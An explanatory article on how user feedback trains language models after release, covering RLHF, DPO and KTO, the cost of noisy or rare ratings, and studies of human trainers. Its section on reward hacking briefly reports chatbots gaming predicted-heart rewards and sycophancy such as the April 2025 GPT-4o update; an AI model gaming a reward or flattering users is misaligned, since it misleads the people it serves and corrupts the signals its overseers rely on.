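# How the Quality and Quantity of User Feedback Limit What AI Models Can Learn After Release

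## How a model learns from its users after release

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Its developer trains it on a huge body of text, trains it further to follow instructions and answer questions, and then releases it. After release, its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed. Users still provide a steady supply of evidence about where the model does well and where it fails when they click a thumbs-up, correct an answer, rephrase a question, or give up and leave. These reactions count as user feedback when they come from ordinary users rather than paid annotators and someone uses them to judge the model's output. A developer can train the model, or its next version, on that feedback. How much the model learns depends on how much feedback comes in and how often it is right.

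### The learning cycle

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran the whole cycle of learning from user feedback on a small scale, using models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters as personal assistants in simulated settings, including an online shop. Each day the model attempted 30 new tasks, and a simulated user reacted in words to each attempt. A filter then selected which attempts to train on. The filter was a fixed rule, the model's own assessment of its work, or a separate model that read the user's reaction. Overnight, a training run used the selected attempts to adjust an adapter, a small add-on to the model. The updated model started the next day's tasks in the morning and was periodically tested on tasks that were never used in training.

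Commercial versions follow the same plan at very different speeds. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta took the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 model versions, beginning in January 2024. After each release, the team logged conversations, removed private material, unsafe material and near-duplicates, and capped each character's share of the sample at 3%. Annotators and statistical models then scored the replies, and the team retrained the chat model and tested it on live traffic. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, completes a cycle in about five hours. It collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns them into training signals, updates the weights, runs automatic tests and releases the result, sometimes several times a day.

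An error can enter at any step, and the cycle carries it forward, because tomorrow's model has learned from whatever got past today's filter.

### Reactions and results

Suppose someone asks a shopping assistant for a waterproof red jacket under $80. If she clicks a thumbs-up under the answer, that is explicit feedback, because she is deliberately rating it. If she rephrases her request, that is implicit feedback, because it suggests the answer didn't give her what she wanted, even though she isn't rating it. The true outcome is whether the jacket that arrives is red, waterproof and under $80. These three signals can easily conflict. She may thank the assistant for trying but buy a jacket elsewhere, or give a thumbs-up to a jacket that later leaks.

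Kongsilp could record the true outcome because the simulated shop scores every purchase. A deployed system seldom has such a score and relies on the signals its interface records. Nie and colleagues experimented with five: whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, and written comments. In the end they used only continuation and the thumbs-up, and only to help select training examples. Papers differ on what they call implicit feedback. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, apply the term to hearts, although a user who adds a heart to a reply is plainly rating it.

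### From reactions to new weights

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to use accepted answers. It raises the probability the model assigns to each token of an accepted answer, given the request. Rejected answers go unused. A bad answer that passes the filter affects the model as strongly as a good one, because the method treats all accepted answers the same way.

Reinforcement learning can also use the information that an answer was poor. It usually starts with a reward model, a second model that learns to predict ratings. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard recipe. Annotators compare two answers to the same request, and the reward model learns a score r for each such that

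P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If the two answers have equal scores, there is a 50% chance that the annotator prefers A. The chance rises to 73% if A scores 1 point higher and 88% if it scores 2 points higher. When the data are single clicks instead of comparisons, the reward model can estimate the probability of a click, as Han and colleagues did with hearts. The chat model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A few ratings can therefore affect training on a vast number of answers that nobody rated, and so can the reward model's mistakes.

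To keep the model from drifting into nonsense that happens to score well, the algorithm subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Write L(y) for the logarithm of the probability that the new model gives answer y, divided by the probability that the starting model gave it. The training run then maximises

average reward − β × average L(y),

where both averages run over the new model's own answers and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of L(y) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

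Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in 2023, drops the separate reward model and trains on pairs directly. For each pair it minimises

−log σ(β × [L(preferred) − L(rejected)]).

At the start of training, both L values are zero and the loss is 0.693. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to about 0.626, so training continues to raise the first probability and lower the second.

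DPO needs two answers to one request, and most users see only one. Some products occasionally show two and ask which is better, and in Kongsilp's shop a failed attempt followed by a successful retry makes a pair. Most everyday feedback, though, is a single judgement of a single answer. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed Kahneman-Tversky optimisation for this kind of data. KTO takes the average drift z, the same KL divergence as above, as its reference point. For an answer with a good label it raises σ(β[L(y) − z]), and for one with a bad label it raises σ(β[z − L(y)]). Good answers thus gain probability relative to the model's general drift, and bad ones lose it. KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, even though each pair had been split into two separately labelled answers, and it still worked with up to 90% fewer good examples. This shows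 that models can learn from single labels, but the labels came from research datasets, so it doesn't show whether live users' clicks are accurate enough to train on.

### On-policy data, A/B tests and reward hacking

Data are on-policy when the model being trained produced the answers in them. Models make different mistakes, so ratings of an older model may correct mistakes the current one no longer makes and miss its new ones. Lambert uses the term more loosely, for data from the current family of models, and considers such data particularly important for training on preferences. User feedback starts out on-policy because people can react only to the model they are using, but it becomes outdated as training changes the weights. Cursor gives this as a reason for its short update cycle.

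Developers test whether a new version is better by running an A/B test, in which they randomly assign users to the old or new model and compare what the two groups do. Nie and colleagues typically gave each group 10% of traffic for a week. They measured breadth, roughly how regularly people used the product, and depth, the amount of use among those who used it at all. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised both measures, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. Random assignment makes it credible that the new models caused these increases. However, more use doesn't necessarily mean more benefit, since people may talk longer to a chatbot that doesn't help them much.

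Cursor retrained Tab, its autocomplete model, using data on which suggestions programmers accepted. According to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate. If both are relative changes over the same amount of typing, programmers accepted only about 1% more suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The improvement would then be mainly fewer interruptions, rather than more useful completions.

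Reward hacking occurs when training raises the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. When Han and colleagues put too much weight on predicted hearts, the chatbot began closing with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, can arise the same way, and Lambert cites OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 as an extreme case. Live tests sometimes catch the problem. The reward model of Nie and colleagues scored their version 12 above its predecessor on an unusually high 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testing. In the live test, depth fell by 2.9%. The team has since treated any win rate above 65% as a warning.

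### Users and paid annotators

Ratings usually come from paid annotators. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for comparison data costs around $500,000, with weekly deliveries over perhaps six weeks, and expects buyers to discard much of the early data. The annotators follow long written instructions that cover priorities and awkward cases. Reactions from users cost almost nothing, and there are far more users than annotators. Cursor reports over 400 million requests a day for Tab alone. But users get no instructions, each judges by their own standard, and only a small minority rate anything.

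Unlike annotators, users know what they wanted. An annotator who reads the jacket conversation has to guess whether the buyer cares more about the colour or the price. Han and colleagues base their case for user feedback on this difference, arguing that training on annotators' ratings optimises for preferences that researchers defined. Developers also want user feedback because it covers the requests people actually make, in their real proportions, and keeps arriving after a labelling contract ends.

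Nie and colleagues had millions of conversations to draw on but kept annotators' comparisons as their main reward. User signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering, whereas the team could control the quality and composition of the annotated data. The team had good reason to prefer the free user signals, so their choice counts against the idea that volume alone makes up for a lack of control.

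### What counts as a benefit

Whether learning from users pays depends on the comparison. One baseline is the frozen model, which Kongsilp includes as a condition with no filter and no nightly training. The other is what the same money and effort would have bought elsewhere:

gain over not learning = success after learning from users − success of the frozen model

gain over the alternative = success after learning from users − success after equal spending on paid labels or a stronger teacher model, whichever does better

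Success here means the true outcome, not the rating. A teacher is a more capable model whose answers or grades serve as training data for a weaker one, and it is a hard alternative for user feedback to beat. Lambert judges that stronger models now write better example answers at scale than most people do. The evidence on preference data is less settled. Academic studies find machine-made comparisons about as good as human ones, but the leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive advantage. A developer whose model is already the best available has no stronger teacher unless it trains one itself, so the main alternative to user feedback is paid labels. A small model on a phone has many possible teachers, so an improvement over its own frozen version is a weak argument for having it learn from its owner.

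### Early experiments

The first of two influential experiments at Facebook, later Meta, allows a rough version of the paid-label comparison. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a "self-feeding" chatbot for small talk. A classifier estimated from the partner's replies whether the partner was satisfied. If the partner seemed satisfied, their next message became an example for the bot to imitate. Otherwise, the bot asked, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?", and learned to predict the answer.

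The bot had to pick the correct next message out of 20. Trained on 20,000 paid human-to-human examples, it was right 30.3% of the time. Adding 120,000 examples from its own conversations, half of each kind, raised accuracy to 39.7%. Training on 60,000 paid examples alone gave 39.1%, so three examples from deployment helped slightly more than one additional paid example. The same addition helped less when the bot started with 131,000 paid examples, raising accuracy only from 44.7% to 46.3%. When the team retrained the bot halfway through collection, fresh feedback improved accuracy by 0.4 points more than stale feedback.

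Training the bot to imitate its own replies made it less accurate, and filtering those replies first still left most of the loss. Adding 32,000 replies that the classifier had rated satisfactory cut accuracy from 30.3% to 22.7%, and adding a similar number of unfiltered replies cut it to 19.3%.

In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) asked which form of feedback helps most. Their chatbots searched the internet for tasks such as finding recipes, and human partners marked each reply good or bad, commented on what was wrong, and supplied a correction. The correction could be a better final answer or a fix to an earlier step, such as a better search query or a pointer to the relevant search result. The table shows the share of replies that human partners then judged good, for two bots of about 3 billion parameters.

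| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Free-text comments | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Good/bad marks | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Corrected final answers | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to individual steps | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Step corrections and good/bad marks | 47.0% | 59.1% |

The figures for good/bad marks come from the best method tried, in which a built-in classifier steers the bot away from bad continuations word by word. Every form of feedback gave better results than no feedback, and for SeeKeR, good/bad marks helped more than rewritten answers.

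In both experiments, however, the "users" were paid crowdworkers. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, workers assessed every reply because the job required it. Members of the public do not have to give feedback, and Xu and colleagues expect that requests for detailed feedback would drive them away, so a real product would largely be unable to collect the kinds of feedback behind the two best rows of the table. Crowdworkers also have little motive to sabotage a bot, while some members of the public will try to teach it falsehoods or abuse. Finally, each worker chose between two tasks drawn at random from a common pool instead of bringing a need of their own, so a person grading advice on hypoallergenic dogs might have had no plan to get a dog, and would never find out whether the advice was any good.

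## Random mistakes in feedback and the extra data they demand

People press the wrong button, misread an answer or rate in a hurry. These mistakes are random if they are equally likely for every answer, and a developer can make up for random mistakes by collecting more ratings. The number of extra ratings needed depends on the flip rate e, the probability that a rating is the opposite of the true outcome (a thumbs-down for an answer that worked, or a thumbs-up for one that didn't).

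### The price of a flip rate

Suppose many users receive the same answer, and it works for a share p of them. Of the users it worked for, a share 1 − e approve. Of the rest, a share e approve by mistake. The approval rate that the developer sees is therefore

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p.

The lone e at the front is the same for every answer, so it cancels when the developer compares two of them, leaving

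visible gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap.

At a flip rate of 0.3, an answer that is actually 10 percentage points better looks only 4 points better. Random variation in the average of n ratings is proportional to 1/√n. To see a gap that is 40% of its original size as clearly as before, the developer has to reduce this variation to 40% too, which takes 1/0.4² = 6.25 times as many ratings. In general, a flip rate of e multiplies the number of ratings needed by 1/(1 − 2e)².

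| Flip rate | How a 10-point gap looks | Ratings needed, relative to error-free ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 points | 1 |
| 0.1 | 8 points | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 6 points | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 4 points | 6.25 |
| 0.4 | 2 points | 25 |
| 0.45 | 1 point | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 points | no number is enough |

If two answers work for 70% and 60% of users and ratings are error-free, the developer needs about 180 ratings of each before the gap is twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. At e = 0.3 the developer needs about 1,230 ratings of each, and at e = 0.4 about 4,980. Both figures are slightly higher than the rule predicts, because flips also push approval rates towards 50%, where individual ratings vary most.

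The number of ratings needed rises so steeply as the flip rate approaches 0.5 that accuracy can matter more than volume. Cutting the flip rate from 0.4 to 0.3 helps as much as quadrupling the number of ratings, whereas cutting it from 0.1 to zero helps only as much as a 1.6-fold increase. Above 0.5, the ratings become informative again because the opposite of each rating is usually right, but only a developer who knew that users were usually wrong could use them this way.

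### Unequal flip rates and corrected training

Polite users may approve of a bad answer more readily than they reject a good one. If a is the chance that a good answer gets a thumbs-down and b is the chance that a bad answer gets a thumbs-up, the same algebra gives a visible approval rate of b + (1 − a − b)p. The gap between two answers is therefore multiplied by 1 − a − b. The better answer still gets the higher approval rate as long as a and b add up to less than 1.

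However, the approval rate that separates good answers from bad ones shifts. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.4, an answer that works for half its users gets 65% approval. An answer that works for only a quarter of users gets 52.5%, so a filter that accepts any answer with majority approval would accept it. This kind of politeness does little harm when a developer ranks answers, but a lot when the developer uses a fixed cut-off to sort them into good and bad.

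Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, worked out two remedies for classifiers that learn from labels with unequal flip rates. One is to move the cut-off, here to 65%, or equivalently to penalise the two kinds of mistake differently. The other is to correct the loss, the number that training tries to minimise. Let G be the loss if an answer counts as good and B the loss if it counts as bad. The corrected version is

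after a thumbs-up: [(1 − b)G − aB] / (1 − a − b)

after a thumbs-down: [(1 − a)B − bG] / (1 − a − b).

With the numbers above, a thumbs-up contributes 1.2G − 0.2B and a thumbs-down contributes 1.8B − 0.8G. A good answer gets a thumbs-up 90% of the time and a thumbs-down 10% of the time, so its average contribution is 0.9(1.2G − 0.2B) + 0.1(1.8B − 0.8G) = G, the same as with error-free ratings. A thumbs-down carries more weight because these users rarely give one to a good answer.

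The methods of Natarajan and colleagues still classified over 88% of cases correctly on artificial data with 40% of the labels corrupted. The methods require the two flip rates, which a developer seldom knows. The team chose the rates by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping whichever worked best on held-out data. With user feedback, the held-out ratings would contain the same kinds of mistakes, so it would be safer to choose the rates using a small sample of verified outcomes.

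Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, carried the correction over to direct preference optimisation, the method that trains on pairs of answers. If users name the wrong winner with probability e, the corrected loss for a pair is

[(1 − e) × loss as rated − e × loss with the pair reversed] / (1 − 2e).

Conservative DPO, which practitioners already used, looks similar but adds the reversed term instead of subtracting it. That teaches the model to be less sure of every pair, but it doesn't recover the loss that clean data would have given. For a simplified class of models, Chowdhury and colleagues proved that the corrected method needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs as ordinary DPO needs with clean data. This is the same factor as for counting thumbs.

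To test the method, they had GPT-2 Large, an early language model, continue film reviews from their first 20 tokens. A separate sentiment classifier scored how positive the result was, and this score served as the true reward. They trained on 10,000 pairs after flipping the preference in each with probability 0.4. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO reached an average reward of 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83, and the corrected version 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO on clean data. When they instead trained a reward model on the noisy pairs and then used reinforcement learning, the correction raised the reward from 0.78 to 0.94, compared with 0.99 for clean data.

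A full recovery is plausible even with 40% of the labels wrong, because by the 25-fold rule 10,000 such pairs are still worth about 400 clean ones, and writing a cheerful review is easy to learn. The flips also had exactly the form the theory assumes. On a harder task, a dialogue dataset from Anthropic, the benefit was smaller. With an assumed flip rate of 0.1, the corrected method improved the win rate of Llama 2 7B by 51.2% over its starting point, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO.

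The correction removes the bias that flips cause, but it can't make up for having too little data. In ordinary DPO, each pair pushes the model with a strength between 0 and 1 (before scaling by β). The correction adds e/(1 − 2e) to that strength, or 2 when e is 0.4. Mislabelled pairs therefore push the model in the wrong direction harder than before, and training works only because correctly labelled pairs outnumber them. With few pairs, random variation in which ones are mislabelled can easily outweigh the effect of the correct labels.

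### When mistakes average out

The optimistic case for user feedback is that a product with millions of users collects so many ratings that individual mistakes cancel out. For that to happen, the mistakes must be independent of the answer being rated, so systematic errors won't cancel. There must also be enough ratings of each kind of behaviour, and users must be judging the same action that the training algorithm credits with their rating.

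Getting enough ratings is already a problem for language models, because they seldom give exactly the same answer twice. Training therefore has to average ratings across similar answers, either in a reward model or in the weights of the chat model. That should work for common requests, but rare requests may have too few similar answers to average. Personalisation makes the shortage worse. Kongsilp's simulated assistant attempted 30 tasks a day for one user. At a flip rate of 0.4, a day's reactions would provide about as much information as one error-free reaction.

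Researchers have studied all three requirements in interactive learning, in which a person watches an agent (a program or robot that acts in some environment) and approves or disapproves as it goes along. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, started from the friendliest case. They assumed that the teacher knows the right action but that each label reaches the agent correctly only with probability C, which is 1 − e. Their algorithm, Advise, counts d, the number of approvals of an action minus the number of disapprovals. If the action was as likely to be right as wrong beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

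P(action is right) = C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d).

With C = 0.7 and three net approvals, this is 0.343/(0.343 + 0.027), or about 0.93. Three approvals with no disapprovals give the same result as 53 approvals with 50 disapprovals, because each disapproval cancels one approval. At C = 0.6, the agent needs seven net approvals to be at least as confident. Net approvals also accumulate more slowly, at an average of 2C − 1 per rating of a right action. Three net approvals at C = 0.7 therefore take seven or eight ratings, while seven at C = 0.6 take about 35. Because a less reliable teacher has to supply more net approvals and supplies each of them more slowly, the number of ratings needed grows roughly with the square of 1/(2C − 1).

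The agent played small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, where it could also learn from the game's score. Advise multiplied the probabilities from the feedback by those the agent had learned for itself. Reward shaping, the traditional method, instead converts each approval into bonus points and each disapproval into penalty points. In the table, 0 means no better than learning from the score alone, and 1 means the maximum possible reward.

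| Simulated teacher | Pac-Man, Advise | Pac-Man, reward shaping | Frogger, Advise | Frogger, reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates every action, always correctly | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Rates 10% of actions, always correctly | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Rates 50% of actions, 80% correctly | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Rates every action, 55% correctly | −0.01 | −0.47 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

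(The original table seems to swap the settings for the second and last of these teachers; the text and graphs of the paper support the reading given here.)

A teacher who rated one action in ten and was always right helped more than one who rated everything and was right 55% of the time. The formula predicts this order, because rating only 10% of actions multiplies the data needed by 10, while a flip rate of 0.45 multiplies it by 100. Reward shaping has no setting for the teacher's reliability, so in Pac-Man the unreliable teacher made the agent perform much worse than it would have by ignoring the feedback. Advise gave the same labels little weight, but it had the advantage of being given C.

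Griffith and colleagues also gave Advise wrong values of C. When the teacher was right 80% of the time but the agent assumed 55%, the feedback had almost no effect. Assuming 100% sped up learning in these two games, but they warn that overconfidence can lock the agent into a bad action, especially when ratings are rare.

### What human trainers do

The simulated teacher was designed to meet every requirement of the averaging argument. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) watched 18 people train a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Each trainer could use a mouse to send a reward from −1 to 1 at any moment, and could attach it to an object such as the bowl. All but one eventually succeeded, but they didn't use the rewards as the algorithm assumed.

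On average, 69.8% of a trainer's rewards were positive. Most trainers were already giving mainly positive rewards in the first quarter of the session, well before Sophie behaved correctly, which counts against the researchers' first suspicion that she had earned more praise as she improved. Some trainers said they believed the robot would learn better from praise. The researchers also suggest that trainers may have stopped giving negative rewards because Sophie showed no immediate reaction to them.

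The harm from overly generous feedback depends on the algorithm. A trainer might send +1 for 90% of good steps and 60% of bad ones, and −1 otherwise. A good step then earns 0.8 on average and a bad one 0.2, so an algorithm that compares single steps still learns to choose the good one. An algorithm that maximises total reward over time can earn more by delaying the end of the task, because five bad steps earn 1.0 on average, while one good step that finishes the task earns 0.8.

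Sophie's trainers also rewarded things that hadn't happened yet. Fifteen of the 18 gave positive rewards to the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf, apparently to mean "use this next". The algorithm credited the reward to whatever Sophie had just done, so collecting more such rewards would have strengthened the wrong lesson. Many trainers adapted to the algorithm and stopped attaching rewards to objects once they noticed that it made no difference. According to MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, the project's web page, an agent designed around these habits learned more quickly.

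MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed that the same person might praise or punish the same action depending on what the learner usually does. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog, whose movements were scripted, to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. For two rounds, the dog either walked straight across the green, took a long route around it, or took the shortest safe route. In the third round, every dog took the long route around the green, and the researchers compared workers' ratings of its first step on a scale from −50 to 50.

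| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Passable | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The trainers of bad dogs were rewarding an improvement, while the other trainers saw behavior that had stayed the same or got worse. Averaging more ratings wouldn't show whether the behavior was good, because the trainers were rating whether it was better than they had come to expect.

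MacGlashan and colleagues model such ratings with the advantage, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

advantage of an action = value of the action − average value of what the learner now does.

Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. The middle action has an advantage of about +1 when the learner nearly always takes the worst action, but about −1 once the learner has mastered the best one. Praise for the best action also fades towards zero as the learner takes it more often, which matches the finding in earlier studies that trainers gradually give less feedback.

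If users of chat assistants judge in the same way, they might give a clumsy early version a thumbs-up and its successor a thumbs-down for equally good answers. A developer who pools ratings from both versions could end up training the new model to imitate the old one. The problem is smaller within a single version, because users judge every answer to a given request against the same expectation, which cancels in a comparison just as the lone e did. The expectation also cancels when a user compares two answers side by side, which is a good reason to prefer paired comparisons, or at least to measure each version's ratings against that version's own average.

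The choice of algorithm also matters. TAMER, an earlier method, treats ratings as samples of a fixed score for each action. MacGlashan and colleagues used it to teach a wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. They gave many rewards in quick succession for staying still. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it one reward, it drove forward. The single reward was weaker than the earlier burst, so it lowered the estimated score for staying still below the score for moving.

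COACH, their own algorithm, makes an action more likely after a positive rating and less likely after a negative one. The robot learned five behaviours this way, each in under two minutes, though the trainer was one of the paper's authors and used strategies that suited the algorithm. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) includes a proof that a variant, E-COACH, converges when feedback equals the advantage exactly, but human trainers can only guess the advantage from the behaviour they have seen.

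### Live feedback over thousands of games

The best evidence that ordinary approval and disapproval can train a model over many rounds comes from *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (Suhr and Artzi, 2022). The study used CerealBar, a game in which two players, a leader and a follower, move around a shared 3D world and collect matching sets of cards. A human leader typed instructions for a follower controlled by a neural network. While the follower moved, the leader could press a positive or negative button, or stop the follower if it was making serious mistakes.

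Each button press counted as +1 or −1 for the action on screen 0.2 seconds earlier, to allow for reaction time. This gave a reward to 63.1% of actions. An action without a reward was given that of the next rewarded action, if there was one within eight steps, which raised coverage to 82.2%. Training then made positively rewarded actions more probable and negatively rewarded ones less probable. For data from earlier rounds, it multiplied each update by the ratio of the action's current probability to its probability when the data was collected, capped at 1. An action that the follower had almost stopped taking therefore caused little further change.

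Suhr and Artzi first trained a follower on 8,790 instructions from games between two people. They then ran 11 rounds of play and retraining, with 3,368 games and 46,573 instructions. Crowdworkers separately judged whether the follower had carried out a sample of instructions correctly. By their judgments, its accuracy rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. The average game score rose from 3.3 to 5.3. Most of the improvement came in the first six rounds.

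Some of the gain could have come from leaders learning what to ask for. To check, the researchers brought back the original follower after the last round and randomly assigned leaders to it or the final one, without telling them which they had. The original follower now got 70.4% of instructions right and the final one 83.6%. So about a fifth of the improvement came from leaders adapting, and training on their feedback raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points over the original follower.

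The feedback was also unusually accurate. The researchers inspected the rewards for 100 randomly chosen instructions and found an error rate of about 7%. If those errors were random, they raised the amount of data needed by only about 35%. Leaders knew what they had asked for, could see immediately whether the follower had turned the wrong way, and scored higher with a better follower. The researchers also used the rules of the game to discard some obvious mistakes, such as praise for picking up a card that didn't match. The leaders were crowdworkers who had passed a quiz and a tutorial, and the 11 rounds cost about $15,900, or 34 cents an instruction. Few users of a commercial product have as much reason to give feedback or can see the result as clearly.

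In a second experiment, Suhr and Artzi ran several versions of the process in parallel for up to five rounds. Borrowing rewards from later actions helped at first, with 80.3% accuracy in the third round against 78.1% without it, but the simpler version soon caught up. Discarding all negative feedback did more lasting harm. In the fourth round, the follower's accuracy was 76.8% without negative feedback and 81.0% with the full method. Collecting only hearts or other signs of approval may similarly reduce the accuracy of a product's model.

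Another version of the model started with about a quarter of the original training data. Its accuracy rose from 34.8% to 64.2% in five rounds, so even a weak model could learn from its users. But leaders gave positive ratings to only 2% of their first-round games with it, and members of the public would probably have stopped using it before it improved.

The comparison with supervised data is the most useful for judging the value of live feedback. Instead of feedback, one follower received recordings of games between two paid players after each round, matched in number to the games the other followers had played. Over the three rounds with enough data, it did about as well as the follower that learned from button presses. Suhr and Artzi conclude that the two kinds of data are roughly equivalent as training signals, but that feedback is cheaper because it needs only one person per game. The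 conditions of this comparison favoured accurate ratings.

### Comments in the style of users

A button press carries very little information, but users sometimes write comments instead. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to produce an answer given both the problem and a comment on that answer. Good and bad answers came with different comments, so the model learned which kind of answer went with each kind of comment. At test time, the researchers put a favourable comment before the problem, and the model wrote the sort of answer that would deserve it. On one set of maths problems, it scored 68.5% after a favourable comment and 17.1% after a harsh one.

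They also varied the quality of the comments. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote two comments on each answer, one in the casual style of a user ("That looks right to me") and one in the style of a professional reviewer. The model being trained had 7 billion parameters and initially averaged 27.0% on five maths benchmarks. Training with user-style comments raised this average by 5.8 points to 32.8%, while reviewer-style comments raised it to 35.3%, which was 2.5 points higher.

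This is encouraging about vague wording, but it is weak evidence about flip rates. The same model wrote both comments in a single response, so the "user" could judge the answer as well as the "reviewer" could. A real user who asks for help with a maths problem often can't tell whether the answer is right. The difference between the two styles was also about the same size as the effect of a routine training choice, halving the batch size, which raised accuracy by 2.4 points in the same set of experiments.

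## Who gives feedback: rare, unrepresentative and hostile raters

More ratings can make up for random mistakes, but most products collect very few. The users who leave ratings also differ from those who don't, and some raters try to mislead the model.

### How few reactions there are

Users of Meta's AI assistant can hold a finger on a reply and add a heart. Han and colleagues found that about 0.1% of replies received one. Suppose Meta runs an A/B test to see whether a new model earns more hearts than the old one. A common rule for the number of replies needed in each arm of the test is

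n = 16p(1 − p)/d²,

where p is the share of replies that get a heart and d is the smallest change worth detecting. The 16 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting such a change at the usual 5% significance level. For that, d has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. The difference between two shares has a variance of about 2p(1 − p)/n, so the multiplier is 2 × 2.8², or roughly 16. To detect a rise of one tenth, from 0.1% to 0.11%, Meta needs

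n = 16 × 0.001 × 0.999 / 0.0001² ≈ 1.6 million replies per arm.

Han and colleagues had about 1 million prompts per arm. The milder of their two heart-trained models earned 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, or roughly 1,097 against 1,000. The increase was only just significant (p = 0.034, 95% confidence interval 0.7% to 19%). A test of this size would fail to detect a true 10% rise about four times in ten. The calculation treats every reply as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger if a few users give many of the hearts.

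When reactions are rare, the rule requires about 1,600 hearts per arm to detect a 10% change, however many replies it takes to collect them. At one heart per thousand replies, a product with 10,000 replies a day, split evenly between two models, would need 320 days. Testing for the same change on a topic that makes up one reply in a thousand would take 1.6 billion replies per arm across all topics. Someone who sends 30 messages a day would leave a heart about once a month, far too little to teach a model that person's tastes. Small products can still detect large changes, since detecting a 50% rise takes only 64,000 replies per arm.

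Published rates from other products are higher, but still low. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found 65 clicks on the dislike button in 40,000 conversations with a mainstream Chinese assistant, even though the users had volunteered to share their logs to improve the service. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) followed 372 programmers using Cider Chat, Google's internal coding assistant, and found thumb ratings on about 200 of 36,000 turns. The highest rate comes from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to American adults in August 2022. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that 31% of BlenderBot 3's users left at least one thumb rating. But BlenderBot 3 was a research project, and many visitors may have come to test it rather than to get something done.

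| Product | Reaction | Rate | Needed per arm to detect a 10% relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Heart | 0.1% of replies | 1.6 million replies |
| Chinese assistant | Dislike | 0.16% of conversations | 1 million conversations |
| Cider Chat | Thumbs up or down | 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations | 265,000 turns |
| BlenderBot 3 | Thumbs up or down | About 4% of replies, 19% of conversations | 38,000 replies |

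Nam and colleagues attribute the low rates to users having no motive to interrupt their work. Some users also don't know that they can give ratings. For *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 users of ChatGPT, 78 of whom had not used ChatGPT's feedback features. The most common reason, given by 35% of the 78, was not knowing about them. A more visible button would therefore bring in more ratings, though perhaps also more careless ones.

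A reward model can make a small number of ratings more useful by scoring the replies that nobody rated. Xu and colleagues tried this with a 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot, scoring its replies from 0 to 100 by how closely they overlapped with reference replies. The original bot scored 16.5. Training directly on users' thumbs ratings lowered this to 15.2, but using the ratings to train a reward model, which then labelled the bot's other replies, raised it to 16.8.

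### Ratings that are missing for a reason

Ratings are missing at random if satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate, once the developer has accounted for known differences such as topic or language. Otherwise, they are missing not at random.

Developers can fairly easily correct for known differences between users who give feedback and those who don't. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, people who used ChatGPT daily were somewhat more likely to give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings than occasional users. (The researchers point out that their sample represents neither ChatGPT users in general nor those who give feedback.) A developer can see how often each person uses the product, so it can give daily users' ratings less weight. It can't do the same for satisfaction, because it doesn't know whether users who give no feedback were satisfied.

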